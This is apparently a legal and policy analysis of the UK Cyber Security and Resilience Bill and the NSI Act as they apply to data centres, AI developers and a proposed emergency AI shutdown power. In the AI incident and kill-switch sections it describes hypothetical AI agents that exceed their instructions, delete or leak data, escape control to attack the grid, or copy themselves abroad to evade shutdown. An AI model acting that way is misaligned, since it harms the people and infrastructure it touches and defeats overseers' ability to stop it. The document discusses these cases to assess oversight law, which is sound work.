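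Other laws support a narrow reading. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 provides separate warrants for intercepting communications and interfering with equipment, and judges must approve most of them. British courts also expect Parliament to use clear words to override basic rights, such as the confidentiality of private communications. If a minister used a general power to "provide information" to collect customers' conversations with a chatbot, a court would probably ask why the government had not obtained a warrant. This argument protects model weights less well, because they are commercial property more than private communications.

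The Bill appears to contain no clear power to take a tenant's model, but it may still allow some orders that would give officials a copy. An express exclusion of such orders would remove the doubt.

### Criticism of the powers

The House of Lords Constitution Committee reported on the Bill on 1 July. It recommended a full right of appeal against enforcement decisions under Part 4, according to Lord Clement-Jones's note on an amendment that would create one. Under the current clauses, the minister who gives an order also decides whether the company has broken it and sets any penalty. The amendment would let the Upper Tribunal, a senior court for appeals against official decisions, reconsider the facts and replace the minister's decision with its own. The company would not have to pay until the appeal was over.

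The amendment would make a modest change by letting a company appeal to a tribunal against a fine imposed by a minister. A company fined by Ofcom under the ordinary regime can already appeal to a tribunal, and it would be odd to give fewer rights to a company facing a much larger fine. The tribunal could hear sensitive evidence without the company present, which deals with the usual objection that an appeal could expose secrets. None of the government's amendments in the September list would create such an appeal.

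The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks how much power a Bill gives ministers, reported on 21 July. It objected to clause 37's power over codes of practice and to a similar power in clause 40, which would let ministers use regulations to change the topics they must cover in their regular reports on how the legislation is working. Lord Clement-Jones proposed removing the clause 40 power as well.

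Both committees reported before the government published the vendor clauses, so neither report covers them. In its August memorandum to the Delegated Powers Committee, the department argued that the additions were reasonable because cyber threats change too quickly for Parliament to pass a new Act each time ministers need to direct another kind of company, and because debates in both Houses would provide enough scrutiny. That is fair for ordinary regulations, but here Parliament would be approving the list of companies that could receive orders, and it might never see the orders.

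Parliament received joint evidence on the Bill from Liberty and Privacy International in February 2026. The two groups had gone to court the year before over a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act, which reportedly required Apple to give the government access to encrypted iCloud data. In that case, the Home Office asked the tribunal to keep even the basic facts of Apple's own legal challenge secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025.

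Martin drew the same comparison, noting that critics had called the secrecy in the Apple case unsustainable. Like Apple, a large AI company has customers in many countries who will want to know whether a government can secretly order changes to the systems that hold their data. The government's main answers are that every order must be necessary and proportionate, that national security directions will go before Parliament by default, and that ministers will publish notices of vendor-related directions. These safeguards help with ordinary orders, but much less when the minister decides that an order has to stay secret.

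### Challenging an order in court

Without a special right of appeal, a company would have to ask the High Court for judicial review. The court decides whether the minister acted lawfully, which is a narrower question than whether the order was a good idea. The company could argue that the minister had misunderstood the power, ignored something important, failed to consult when the law required it, or imposed a disproportionate burden. It could also rely on the right to property under the Human Rights Act 1998, which protects companies as well as people.

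An operator challenging the order in court would have to act promptly, and within three months at most. The order would remain binding unless the court suspended it, and judges are reluctant to suspend a measure that ministers say protects national security. An operator told to disconnect a tenant would therefore probably have to do so before the court heard its challenge.

Courts also defer considerably to ministers on security questions. In 2021 the Supreme Court upheld the decision not to let Shamima Begum return to Britain to fight the loss of her citizenship, and criticised the Court of Appeal for replacing the Home Secretary's view of the security risk with its own. A company would be unlikely to overturn an order only by disputing the intelligence assessment behind it.

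But a company can win a legal challenge to an order made on national security grounds. In 2009 the Treasury ordered British financial companies to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of fears about Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court struck the order down in 2013. Most of the judges found that the Treasury had no good reason to single out one bank when others posed a similar risk, and that it should have given the bank a chance to respond. The Treasury later settled the bank's claim for compensation. A foreign chip maker or AI developer could make much the same argument if ministers acted against it and left similar suppliers alone.

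Secret evidence would make the case harder for the company to fight. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a court can consider sensitive material in a closed hearing that excludes the company and its own lawyers. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, represents the company's interests there but normally can't discuss the secret material with it, so the company may lose without learning why.

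An order not to disclose a direction could cause trouble even earlier, because the vendor clauses contain no express exception for talking to a lawyer. Ministers can give permission, and a court would be very unlikely to uphold a refusal. A careful company would want that permission in writing before it called anyone.

Tenants and suppliers could also seek judicial review of an order that directly affected them, but only if they knew about it. If an operator shut off a developer's servers to comply with an order, it might tell the developer only that it could not explain why. The developer could sue for breach of contract, and the operator might then need the minister's permission to tell the court the reason for the shutdown. The operator would have a strong defence that the law required it to act, and the vendor clauses do not provide compensation for tenants.

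## AI incident powers and the proposed emergency shutdown power

A national security direction requires a threat to a company's systems, whether or not AI is involved. In October 2026 the government proposed separate powers for cyber incidents involving AI, including a power to make developers test their models. In September it had rejected a stronger proposal from MPs and peers for a legal power, often called a kill switch, to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

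### The change of approach in October 2026

Early in 2026, the government answered questions about AI in the Bill by saying that other laws already applied. Narayan, the minister for AI, announced a different approach in the written statement of 12 October. The statement warned of serious incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves) "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". It gave three examples of what the Bill might add: a way to identify and report near misses, measures to reduce AI-driven risk across organisations, and a way to understand AI incidents so that others could learn from them.

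Narayan promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. The government tabled its amendment seven days later, which left very little time for discussion and may be why so much of the detail has to wait for regulations.

MPs had already debated a smaller version of the idea, Amendment 6, on 16 June. It would have given the NCSC, as the national incident response team, 72 hours to send the AI Security Institute technical information about any reported incident that materially involved machine learning. People who understand AI would have received the information, but they could have worked only with what the victim knew. MPs did not vote on the amendment.

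Narayan's statement also described work that needs no legislation. Officials are planning how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm, including how to "contain the risks". The government will also explore how British hardware expertise could help verify companies' claims about how they develop and run AI. Equipment that could show what a cluster was doing would be very useful in a colocation building. For now this is only a research aim, and no operator has to install such equipment.

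The AI Security Institute's tests of new models remain voluntary. Its scientists were evaluating the latest models in October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But ministers had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain" access to models before release, which suggests that this access was not guaranteed.

### Which incidents the amendment covers

The October amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again, according to Telecompaper. This leaves out many harms that AI can cause without a security breach, such as injury from a chatbot's dangerous medical advice or fraud using deepfakes.

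At least three kinds of event could reasonably count as an AI cyber security incident:

- an attacker uses an AI model to break into an electricity company's network;
- an attacker tampers with an AI system that a hospital relies on;
- an AI agent with legitimate access to a company's systems goes beyond its instructions and deletes or leaks data.

An AI agent that exceeds its instructions is the hardest case to fit into cyber security law, because it may have had permission to use every system it damaged. Narayan's statement referred to "loss of control risks" as well as cyber risks, so ministers evidently had such cases in mind. The later regulations will need to make clear whether they cover such cases.

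A regulated company would have to report many of these events anyway, because the Bill's general definition of an incident does not depend on the cause. Finding out why the AI behaved as it did is harder. A hospital can describe what an agent did to its records, but the developer has the model, knows how it was trained and may hold the most detailed logs. Under the ordinary rules, a developer that only rents computing has no duty to investigate.

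### Who could be investigated or made to test a model

In the UnHerd opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) described the amendment as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. The government could also require developers to test their own models and sanction those that refused. These powers would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world.

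The AI incident powers would cover AI developers, which the ordinary regime mostly leaves alone. If an American developer's AI agent damaged a British hospital's systems, an investigator could go directly to the developer, even if it only rented its chips.

A useful test would try to reproduce the incident. Investigators would need the same version of the model, the instructions it had received and a safe copy of the systems it was using. They would need to run the test many times, because a model can respond differently to the same request. If the agent misbehaved in three runs out of a thousand, a single clean run would prove very little. They could then change one thing at a time, such as the agent's instructions or its access to a database, to see what affected its behaviour.

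The government could do all of this without holding the model weights. The developer could run the tests on its own computers, or let the AI Security Institute use the model through a controlled connection. Investigators would need more help with a model that the developer had since withdrawn or updated, so a duty to preserve the old version and its logs might be as important as the power to order a test. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, would be easier to study because investigators could run it themselves.

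Smith argues that the Bill could cover a model and its developer if an energy company or data centre used the model, because the developer could become a critical supplier. This is possible, but only if an incident at the developer would threaten serious disruption. An energy company's use of a chatbot to draft emails would not meet that test, but its use of a model to help balance supply and demand might. A developer that had only published its model's weights could also argue that it supplied nothing to the energy company.

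Enforcement abroad would depend on what the developer had in Britain. Several large American AI companies have offices and customers in the country, which gives ministers some leverage. A small foreign developer with neither could ignore a demand at little risk, and British inspectors could not enter its premises without the cooperation of that country's authorities.

The size of any penalty would matter mainly to large companies. If ministers applied the Bill's existing limits of 4% or 10% of worldwide turnover to AI investigations, a developer with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined up to £800 million or £2 billion.

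Companies will not know exactly what they must do until ministers have consulted industry and made the secondary legislation. Royal Assent alone would not oblige a developer to test anything.

Smith also objected that the amendment came late, after the committees of both Houses had finished their detailed scrutiny. It arrived for the Lords report stage, the last substantive opportunity to change the Bill in that House, and Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. The criticism is fair, because the power covers a whole industry. The consultation should improve the detail, but Parliament will only be able to accept or reject the resulting regulations.

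### Whether the powers could delay British access to models

Smith's main objection is that Britain depends on foreign models and would suffer if it discouraged their developers. Smith argues that the country has no general-purpose AI developer of its own. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but is American-owned. Smith also points out that in October researchers used OpenAI's tools to help find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. A country that gets the best models late may be slower to find such flaws.

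The government itself uses AI for cyber defence. In two pilot programmes, officials used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code, according to Narayan. Ministers now want to extend this work urgently, so a long delay to a new model would affect the government too.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI as evidence that regulation already causes delays. According to the research, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Smith attributes this to "regulatory friction".

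These figures are weak evidence against the amendment. They cover releases before it existed, when Britain had no general AI statute, so they cannot measure its effect. Companies may also launch in one country first because they are short of computing capacity or want to test a product in a smaller market. OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, reached Britain almost three months after its December 2024 launch in the United States, but the gap alone does not prove that a particular law caused the delay.

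The difference between Britain and the EU is also fairly small. Even if EU regulation explained all of it, raising Britain to the EU's rate would delay or withhold four more releases in every hundred. Those four could still be important. Losing a leading model for six months could matter far more than a two-week delay to a minor update, but both count equally in a percentage that combines delayed and withheld releases.

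The design of the powers matters more than the 7% figure. Requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model would delay every launch. The government's amendment is aimed at learning from incidents, so a developer should be able to release a model first and deal with investigators only if something goes wrong. Some companies might still hold back a model if they feared open-ended inspections or the exposure of trade secrets. Clear limits on when an investigation can start and who sees the results would reduce that risk.

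Foreign governments can also interrupt British users' access to AI models. In the June debate in the UK Parliament, Dame Chi Onwurah pointed to the US government's recent decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. That decision affected British users regardless of the UK's own AI rules.

### Alex Sobel's shutdown clause

Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026) proposed the kill switch in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a new clause on "last-resort powers" over data centres and AI. Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. One of the Conservatives was George Freeman, a former science minister.

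The clause would only have allowed ministers to make regulations under clause 29 of the Bill. Those regulations could then have let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of a data centre or of "AI systems used or deployed by a data centre". In a shared building, shutting down the whole site would disconnect every tenant, while an order about one AI system might leave other tenants unaffected.

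An emergency had three elements. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that:

- something had compromised the security or operation of one or more relevant computer systems;
- the use or operation of an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise;
- the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to the country's defence, intelligence or security capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

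Some of this was wider than the word "catastrophic" implies. The clause also covered "non-autonomous means", so the AI did not have to be acting on its own. If criminals used a popular AI model to help write ransomware and then disabled hospitals across England, the model would have contributed to large-scale disruption of an essential service. A minister could arguably have shut down the model for all its British users, although the criminals might have switched to another one. The clause also lacked clause 43's express requirement that an order be necessary and proportionate, though a company could still have relied on its property rights in court.

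The clause was also too narrow for its purpose. It treated an AI system as "used or deployed" only if the system was available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. If an unreleased model escaped its controls on a British cluster and attacked the electricity grid, it would not have met this definition, so there would have been no "emergency" and no power to shut down the data centre. The same would be true of a model that ran on chips in Britain but served only customers abroad.

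ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents the clause as potentially the first law to define superintelligence. ControlAI, a campaign group that worked with Sobel on the proposal, bases this on the clause's description of AI that could compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and upend international stability. That description appears in a list of dangers that ministers would have to cover in a report every six months. It is a much weaker legal definition than ControlAI suggests, because it does not affect when a shutdown is allowed and it covers a broader group of systems that includes superintelligent AI.

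### Equipment, drills and review by the High Court

Sobel's clause would have required regulations making operators of data centres used for AI prepare for a shutdown. Operators would have needed the equipment to carry one out and a secure way for the Secretary of State to contact them, and would have had to hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

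Operators need to prepare for an emergency shutdown because data centres are built to stay on. If someone cuts the mains supply, batteries take over at once and generators usually start soon afterwards. The shutdown procedure therefore needs to cover the back-up power too, and staff need to know which tenants each switch will affect.

Disconnecting a cluster from outside networks may be a better first step than cutting its power. Disconnection would stop an AI agent from attacking other organisations while leaving the evidence in the computers' memory. Turning the machines off would erase much of that evidence and could destroy any training progress since the developer last saved a copy. The cloud provider or developer could often stop one model and leave the rest of the cluster running, but the clause placed the preparation duties on data centre operators. In a colocation building, the operator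 might have had to practise cutting off whole racks because it could not control the software on them.

Sobel's clause would have made it a criminal offence for an operator to fail to prepare, but it set no penalty. Ministers could also have taken powers to close premises or turn off systems themselves if they reasonably believed that an operator was committing this offence or was about to. The clause did not expressly make it an offence to disobey the shutdown order, and would have left that to the regulations.

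If ministers had used these direct powers, they would have had to give the operator or provider written reasons as soon as reasonably practicable and tell it about its right to go to the High Court. The court could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements, added new ones or ordered compensation. These remedies would have been more generous than those in judicial review, where compensation is rare.

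But the right to this review applied only when ministers stepped in themselves. An operator that obeyed a shutdown order voluntarily would apparently have had to rely on judicial review, a weaker remedy. The clause also did not mention tenants, so a bank whose servers were shut down because of an AI developer in the same building would have had no express right to be told why or to claim compensation.

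The Secretary of State would have had to report each shutdown order and the reasons for it to Parliament within seven days, and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. The clause made no exception for secrecy, unlike the Bill's rules on national security directions.

### The proposal in Parliament

MPs debated Sobel's shutdown clause on 16 June, along with many other clauses. They voted three times that day, but not on this clause, and the Bill went to the Lords without it.

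Lord Clement-Jones, who also proposed several of the changes to Part 4, put forward a version of the power when peers met in committee in early September. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, reported that its supporters saw it as a "vital safety net". The Bill was in Grand Committee, where peers do not hold votes and can change a Bill only if nobody objects, so they could not have added the power against the government's wishes.

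The government had rejected the proposal by 11 September, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Some headlines attributed the rejection to Parliament. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian article, did so in its title, but its text explained that ministers had declared their opposition and Parliament had not yet voted.

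The proposed shutdown power very probably did not survive into the November exchanges between the Houses. If peers had added it at report stage, ministers would have needed MPs to remove it, and a vote would have been likely. But the only Commons vote on 24 November was on a proposed change to Lords Amendment 33, not on removing a Lords amendment. The next Lords stage, which Business Quarter gave as 7 December, is normally limited to points on which the Houses still disagree, so it would be very hard to introduce a new shutdown power then.

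### The arguments over a kill switch

Supporters argue that Britain is unprepared for an attack that moves faster than Parliament can. Sobel told The Telegraph, in a quotation ControlAI published, that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". Sobel also wrote an article for ControlAI titled "Britain is not sovereign without an AI kill switch". In the Commons, Sobel pointed out that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them.

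An emergency shutdown power makes some sense even if one does not expect superintelligence. An ordinary AI agent with stolen passwords could do a lot of damage in a few hours, and its developer might be asleep in another time zone or unwilling to accept that its product was responsible. A data centre operator that disconnected a customer on its own initiative might be sued for breach of contract. A lawful order would settle who should act and protect the operator when it complied.

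The government resisted mainly because it believed that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same model remained available or another country developed one, according to Slashdot. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, had some sympathy with the decision. He thought one country's shutdown switch would be largely ineffective without cooperation from AI providers and the operators of the wider infrastructure, Monitor reported.

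This argument is strong for models that are available worldwide. A developer can serve British customers from Ireland or Virginia, and a shutdown in London would not affect the computers there. If the model's weights are public, nobody can recall them. In these cases, turning off a British data centre might hurt the country's hospitals and businesses more than the attacker.

The objection that copies of an AI agent could keep running abroad is weaker when the danger comes from computers in Britain. If an agent running near London is attacking the electricity grid, disconnecting the agent stops that attack even if other copies exist elsewhere. It could also give the government a few hours to warn other countries. How useful those hours would be depends on how easily the agent could move, and an agent that had already copied itself abroad would be much harder to stop.

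A shutdown could also cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Large data centres run services for hospitals, banks and government departments, so turning one off because of a false alarm might cause "large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services". Regular drills would reduce this danger by showing operators which services depend on which data halls.

The shutdown equipment would need protection too. In the June debate in the UK Parliament, the chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy said Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, raising fears that someone could disable a whole public transport network. A remote switch for Britain's AI data centres would be an equally attractive target. A secure telephone line to trained staff would be slower but safer, and Sobel's clause would have allowed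 ministers to choose this option.

Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. The proposed power would let ministers shut down a system, but it would not help if a foreign company or government turned off one that Britain needs.

### Whether ministers could already order a shutdown

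A national security direction could probably require a shutdown in some cases, because the actions listed in clause 43 are only examples. If an AI agent had broken into a cloud provider's management systems, a minister could order the provider to stop the agent and, if nothing less would work, turn off the affected servers.

It would be harder for a minister to stop an AI agent that does its damage outside the data centre running it. An agent might run on rented chips near London while attacking an electricity company in Scotland. The electricity company's systems would be compromised, so a minister could order that company to cut its connections. But the data centre and the cloud provider might be working as intended. It would be hard to say that anyone had compromised their systems, and without that a minister could not direct them to stop the agent. Sobel's clause would have solved this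 problem, because it allowed the compromised system and the data centre to belong to different companies.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets the government make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including through disruption to energy, communications or health services. The regulations can prohibit activities, take over property and give ministers new functions. An AI-driven attack that was shutting down power stations would very likely qualify, and the regulations could require a data centre to disconnect a tenant.

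| | National security direction | Civil Contingencies Act | Sobel's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on 6 December 2026 | Awaiting Royal Assent | In force | Not added by the Commons; opposed by the government |
| What triggers it | A compromise of the recipient's own systems that puts national security at risk | An emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security | An AI-related compromise of important systems that poses a catastrophic risk |
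| Shutdown drills for data centres | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Role of Parliament | Sees the order unless ministers keep it secret | Regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them | Receives a report within seven days, followed if possible by a debate |

The 2004 Act allows emergency regulations only if the need is urgent, existing laws are inadequate or too slow, and the measures are proportionate. The regulations last no more than 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. Governments have been very reluctant to use these powers and chose other legislation even during the Covid pandemic.

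The government could probably find legal authority to shut down a British data centre in a catastrophe, but officials might be drafting the regulations during the attack. They would then have to find the right operator, who may never have practised disconnecting an AI cluster and may not know which racks to turn off. Ministers could fix much of this without an emergency shutdown power in the Bill. They already plan to work out how the government should respond to harmful AI agents, and could invite operators, cloud providers and developers to rehearse a shutdown together.

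## When ministers can review a purchase of data centres or AI assets

The Bill's orders would respond to risks in a company's systems or from its suppliers. Under the NSI Act, ministers can act when somebody gains control of a company or an asset, even if nothing has gone wrong. The Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones.

A trigger event is a gain of control large enough for ministers to review. Ministers can call it in for a full assessment, even before the deal completes, if they reasonably suspect that it has created, or may create, a risk to national security.

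### Gaining control of a company

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* sets out four ways of gaining control of a company, partnership, trust or other organisation:

- the buyer's shareholding rises above 25%, above 50%, or to 75% or more;
- its share of the votes crosses one of the same thresholds;
- it gains enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution governing the company's affairs;
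- it gains the ability "materially to influence" the company's policy.

An investor that raises its stake from 20% to 30% of the shares crosses a threshold, but a later rise from 30% to 45% does not cross another, even though it may bring much more power in practice.

Material influence has no minimum shareholding. Suppose a chip maker buys 12% of a British cloud provider, gets a seat on its board and already supplies all its chips. The provider might find it hard to adopt a strategy that the chip maker opposed, so ministers could reasonably treat the deal as a trigger event. Ministers can use this ground only once for each investor in a company, because an investor who already has material influence can't gain it again.

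Shares held through other companies count too. If an American group owns a British data centre operator and another company buys the whole group, the buyer also gains control of the operator, even though the operator's direct shareholder has not changed.

### Gaining control of an asset

The Act covers three kinds of asset: land, movable physical property such as servers, and "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value. Its examples of information include trade secrets, databases, source code, algorithms and software. Model weights that cost a developer hundreds of millions of pounds to produce are clearly information with economic value, although the Act's non-exhaustive list doesn't mention them.

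No percentage thresholds apply to assets. A company gains control if it acquires a right or interest that lets it use the asset, use it more than before, or direct how somebody else uses it. Using an asset includes altering, destroying or disposing of it. A tenant or licensee can therefore gain control without owning the asset. Individuals acting for private purposes are exempt unless they acquire land or certain export-controlled items.

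A gain of control must come from a right or interest in the asset, so the Act does not cover someone who steals a copy of a model. A business that downloads an open-weight model gets a right to use it under the model's licence, so on a literal reading every such download is a trigger event. Ministers would have little reason to call one in for review, because anybody else could download the same file.

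### Foreign companies and assets

A foreign company is covered only if it carries on activities in the UK or supplies goods or services to people there. An American developer that sells a chatbot to British customers meets this test, even if it has no British office and runs the model in Virginia. If a Gulf investment fund bought 30% of that developer, ministers could in principle call in the purchase for review.

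Land and equipment in the UK are covered regardless of who uses them. Those abroad are covered only if someone uses them in connection with activities in the UK or to supply people there. Information must meet the same test wherever it is stored. A model used to answer UK customers' questions easily meets it. A developer that only kept a backup copy of its weights on a UK server could argue that nobody was using them in connection with activities in the UK.

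The test is how the asset is used, which may differ from how the buyer plans to use it. If an American developer licenses a model to a company in Singapore while the same weights are used to serve customers in Britain, the licence might be a trigger event even if the Singaporean company has no plans to do business in the UK.

### Deals that buyers must notify

A buyer must get approval in advance only if it gains control of a company or other organisation that carries on a listed activity in the UK, either by crossing a shareholding or voting threshold or by gaining the power to pass or block resolutions. Buyers don't have to notify the government when they gain only material influence or acquire an asset. Ministers could extend this duty to some assets by regulation, but have not done so.

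In every other case, notification is voluntary. The buyer, the seller or the company itself can tell the government about a deal to find out whether ministers will call it in. Once ministers have cleared a notified deal, they can normally reopen it only if somebody gave them false or misleading information.

The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) reported 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, up 16% on the previous year. Ministers called in 4.4% of the 1,220 notifications they reviewed, or about 54. They issued 60 call-in notices in total, so probably only a few concerned deals that nobody had notified. Ministers have a very wide legal power to call in such deals, but they seem to use it sparingly.

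### How the law now defines the three relevant sectors

Regulations made in November 2021, *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), list the activities in a schedule for each of the 17 sectors. Three schedules are especially important for hosted AI compute.

Broadly, the data infrastructure schedule covers companies that own, run or manage infrastructure used to store, process or carry data for certain public authorities, or to exchange traffic between public telecoms networks. It also covers some contractors with access to that infrastructure. A colocation company with only private customers may therefore fall outside it, even if its data centres contain thousands of AI chips.

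The AI schedule defines artificial intelligence as technology for programming or training a device or software to do three things in pursuit of an objective. It must perceive its environment through data, interpret data in a way designed to approximate human thinking, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. But a company is covered only if it researches AI, or develops products that use it, for one of these purposes:

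- identifying or tracking objects, people or events;
- advanced robotics;
- cyber security.

A start-up that trains a model only to draft contracts would probably fall outside this definition. A large developer that does its research in Britain would find it much harder to stay outside, because the best general-purpose models can now find serious flaws in software and developers deliberately work on that ability. An American developer that only rents chips in Britain to answer customers' questions has a stronger case for falling outside it, because running a finished model is not obviously research or development.

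The computing hardware schedule mainly covers companies with intellectual property in the design of processors, the instructions they follow or the low-level code that controls them, as well as companies that work on processors' built-in security. This clearly includes a chip designer such as Arm, but does not seem to include a cloud provider that buys finished chips and rents them out, however many it owns.

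### The planned changes for data centres and AI

The government consulted on new definitions between July and October 2025. It proposed adding all "third-party operated" data centres, along with some cloud and managed service providers. The term seems to mean data centres run for other organisations, so a site that a company used only for its own computing would probably stay outside this sector.

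Several respondents wanted a minimum threshold so that buyers would not have to notify the government of purchases of unimportant sites. The UK Government refused in its March 2026 response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). It argued that a threshold could exclude small data centres doing critical work, and that one buyer might buy many small sites without reaching the threshold.

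This differs from the Bill, which regulates data centres that serve other organisations only from 1 MW upwards. The difference is reasonable because a company regulated under the Bill would have security duties for as long as it ran the site, whereas a buyer has to notify a purchase only once, and ministers clear most purchases within six weeks. The buyer's legal costs might still be large compared with the price of a very small colocation company.

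Work for public authorities would move to the schedule on critical suppliers to government, which would cover certain services for 24 ministerial departments and other named bodies. The computing hardware schedule would become part of a new semiconductors schedule.

The narrower AI schedule would leave out businesses that only use licensed AI systems, including those that test and adjust them as part of routine deployment. But the consultation also proposed including companies that create AI or improve its capabilities, which could cover a general-purpose developer more clearly than the present list of purposes does. Some respondents suggested a threshold based on computing power, but the government's list of planned revisions did not include one.

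The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted that the government expected the whole package to result in between 10 fewer and about 35 more notifications a year. An extra 35 would add less than 3% to the latest annual total. Some respondents thought the government had underestimated the increase from data centres. The UK Government kept its estimate but admitted that the available data made it difficult to predict the number accurately.

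None of these changes appears to be in force. In March the minister then in charge, Darren Jones, promised to put the new regulations before Parliament later in 2026. In July the Cabinet Office said the government still intended to do this, and there is no sign that ministers had made the regulations by 6 December. A sale agreed now but completed after the new rules start might need approval, unless the regulations exempt it.

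### How long a review takes

The government first decides whether a notice contains enough information. The screening period of 30 working days begins only once it has accepted the notice and told the sender. If ministers then call in the deal, a separate assessment begins.

| Stage | Length | What the minister must think |
|---|---|---|
| Screening a notified deal | Up to 30 working days | No suspicion needed |
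| Initial assessment after call-in | 30 working days | There are reasonable grounds to suspect that the deal may create a national security risk |
| Additional assessment | 45 working days | There are reasonable grounds to believe that the deal has created or would create a risk, and more time is needed |
| Extension agreed with the buyer | As long as both agree in writing | A risk is more likely than not, and time is needed to consider a final order |

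Even without an agreed extension, screening and assessment can take 105 working days, or about five months. Time ministers spend waiting for answers to a formal demand for information doesn't count towards the assessment period. The delay can be expensive for a company buying AI chips, which lose value as newer ones come out. The buyer can refuse an extension, but it may prefer to keep negotiating if it thinks ministers would otherwise block the deal.

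If notification is voluntary, the parties can go ahead with the deal during the review unless ministers order them to wait.

Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, ministers can require anyone in the UK, not only the buyer and seller, to provide information or give evidence in person, if this is proportionate and helps them carry out their functions under the Act. During the sale of a data centre, for example, they could ask the operator for its tenants' contracts or ask a cloud provider how many chips it keeps there. They couldn't use the power for a general survey of AI clusters unrelated to an acquisition.

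People outside the UK can receive these demands only if they have certain connections to it, such as being British, doing business there or acquiring a British company. A foreign buyer of model weights can also receive them if the weights are used in connection with activities carried on in the UK. If the developer only supplies British customers from abroad, ministers might be able to call in the deal but have no power to question a buyer with no other connection to Britain.

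### Time limits for deals that nobody notified

Ministers can call in a completed deal up to five years after it takes place, but no more than six months after they become aware of it. If a foreign company bought a data hall in March 2024 and ministers learned of it in June 2026, they would have until December 2026 to call it in. Both limits apply only to completed deals, so ministers can call in a planned deal even if they have known about it for a year.

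The Act also covers some deals from between 12 November 2020 and 4 January 2022, when it came into force. If ministers did not know about one of these deals when the Act came into force, they have five years starting that day, ending on 3 January 2027. The six-month limit still applies if they find out sooner.

Ministers can give only one call-in notice for each trigger event. If they review a foreign developer's lease and clear it, they normally can't review it again, even if relations with the developer's home country later worsen.

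### How ministers judge the risk

Before using the call-in power, ministers must publish a statement on how they expect to use it, and they must take that statement into account. The statement does not limit the power. The current version, issued under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* and updated in May 2024, divides the risk into three parts.

Target risk concerns what the company or asset does, or could do. Ministers may consider whether a purchase could disrupt critical national infrastructure, make the country dangerously dependent on one company or give a hostile state new technology. They can consider several purchases together, so an investor's fifth data centre may worry them more than its first. For land, they consider what is nearby and how the buyer plans to use the site.

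Acquirer risk is the risk posed by the buyer. Ministers say they won't judge a buyer on its country of origin alone, and don't assume that state-owned investors are more dangerous than private ones. They do consider whether a foreign law could force the buyer to share data with an intelligence agency, and who is really providing the money. A British buyer can also pose a risk if it has poor information security. According to RUSI, 52% of the deals ministers called in during 2025–26 involved British buyers, 30% involved Chinese buyers and 23% involved American buyers. These figures overlap because one deal can have buyers from several countries.

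Control risk concerns how much power the buyer gets. A passive investor with no board seat is usually less worrying than a company that will run the site. Loans can also matter if the lender could later convert its debt into shares.

Ministers consider the three risks together, but a very sensitive target can be enough to justify a closer look. In one of the statement's examples, a British investor buys 49% of an AI start-up. The investor seems low-risk, although its fund structure makes the ultimate owners unclear. Ministers might still call in the deal because the technology could have military uses.

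The statement also says that ministers will use the power solely to protect national security, so they shouldn't call in a sale to save jobs or get cheaper computing for the NHS. But the Act does not define national security, and the statement covers the risks of depending on a supplier. If most of the computing for defence AI came from one foreign company, that company's purchase of another large cluster could be both an economic and a security concern, and ministers would have a good argument for reviewing it.

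### What happens if a buyer misses a required notice

A notifiable purchase completed without approval is void, so the seller in principle still owns the shares, and anything the buyer has done as a shareholder is open to challenge. This could cause serious problems for a data centre operator whose new owner has already replaced the directors or borrowed against the business. A foreign court might not treat the sale of shares in a foreign parent company as void.

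Ministers can retrospectively validate a purchase that is void because they were not notified. Within six months of learning about it, they must either call it in or give a validation notice, which makes the purchase valid as if they had approved it at the time. Anyone materially affected, such as a lender, can also apply for validation before ministers act. If ministers accept the application, they have 30 working days to validate the purchase or call it in. The five-year limit on call-ins does not apply to void purchases, so a failure to notify can still cause problems many years later.

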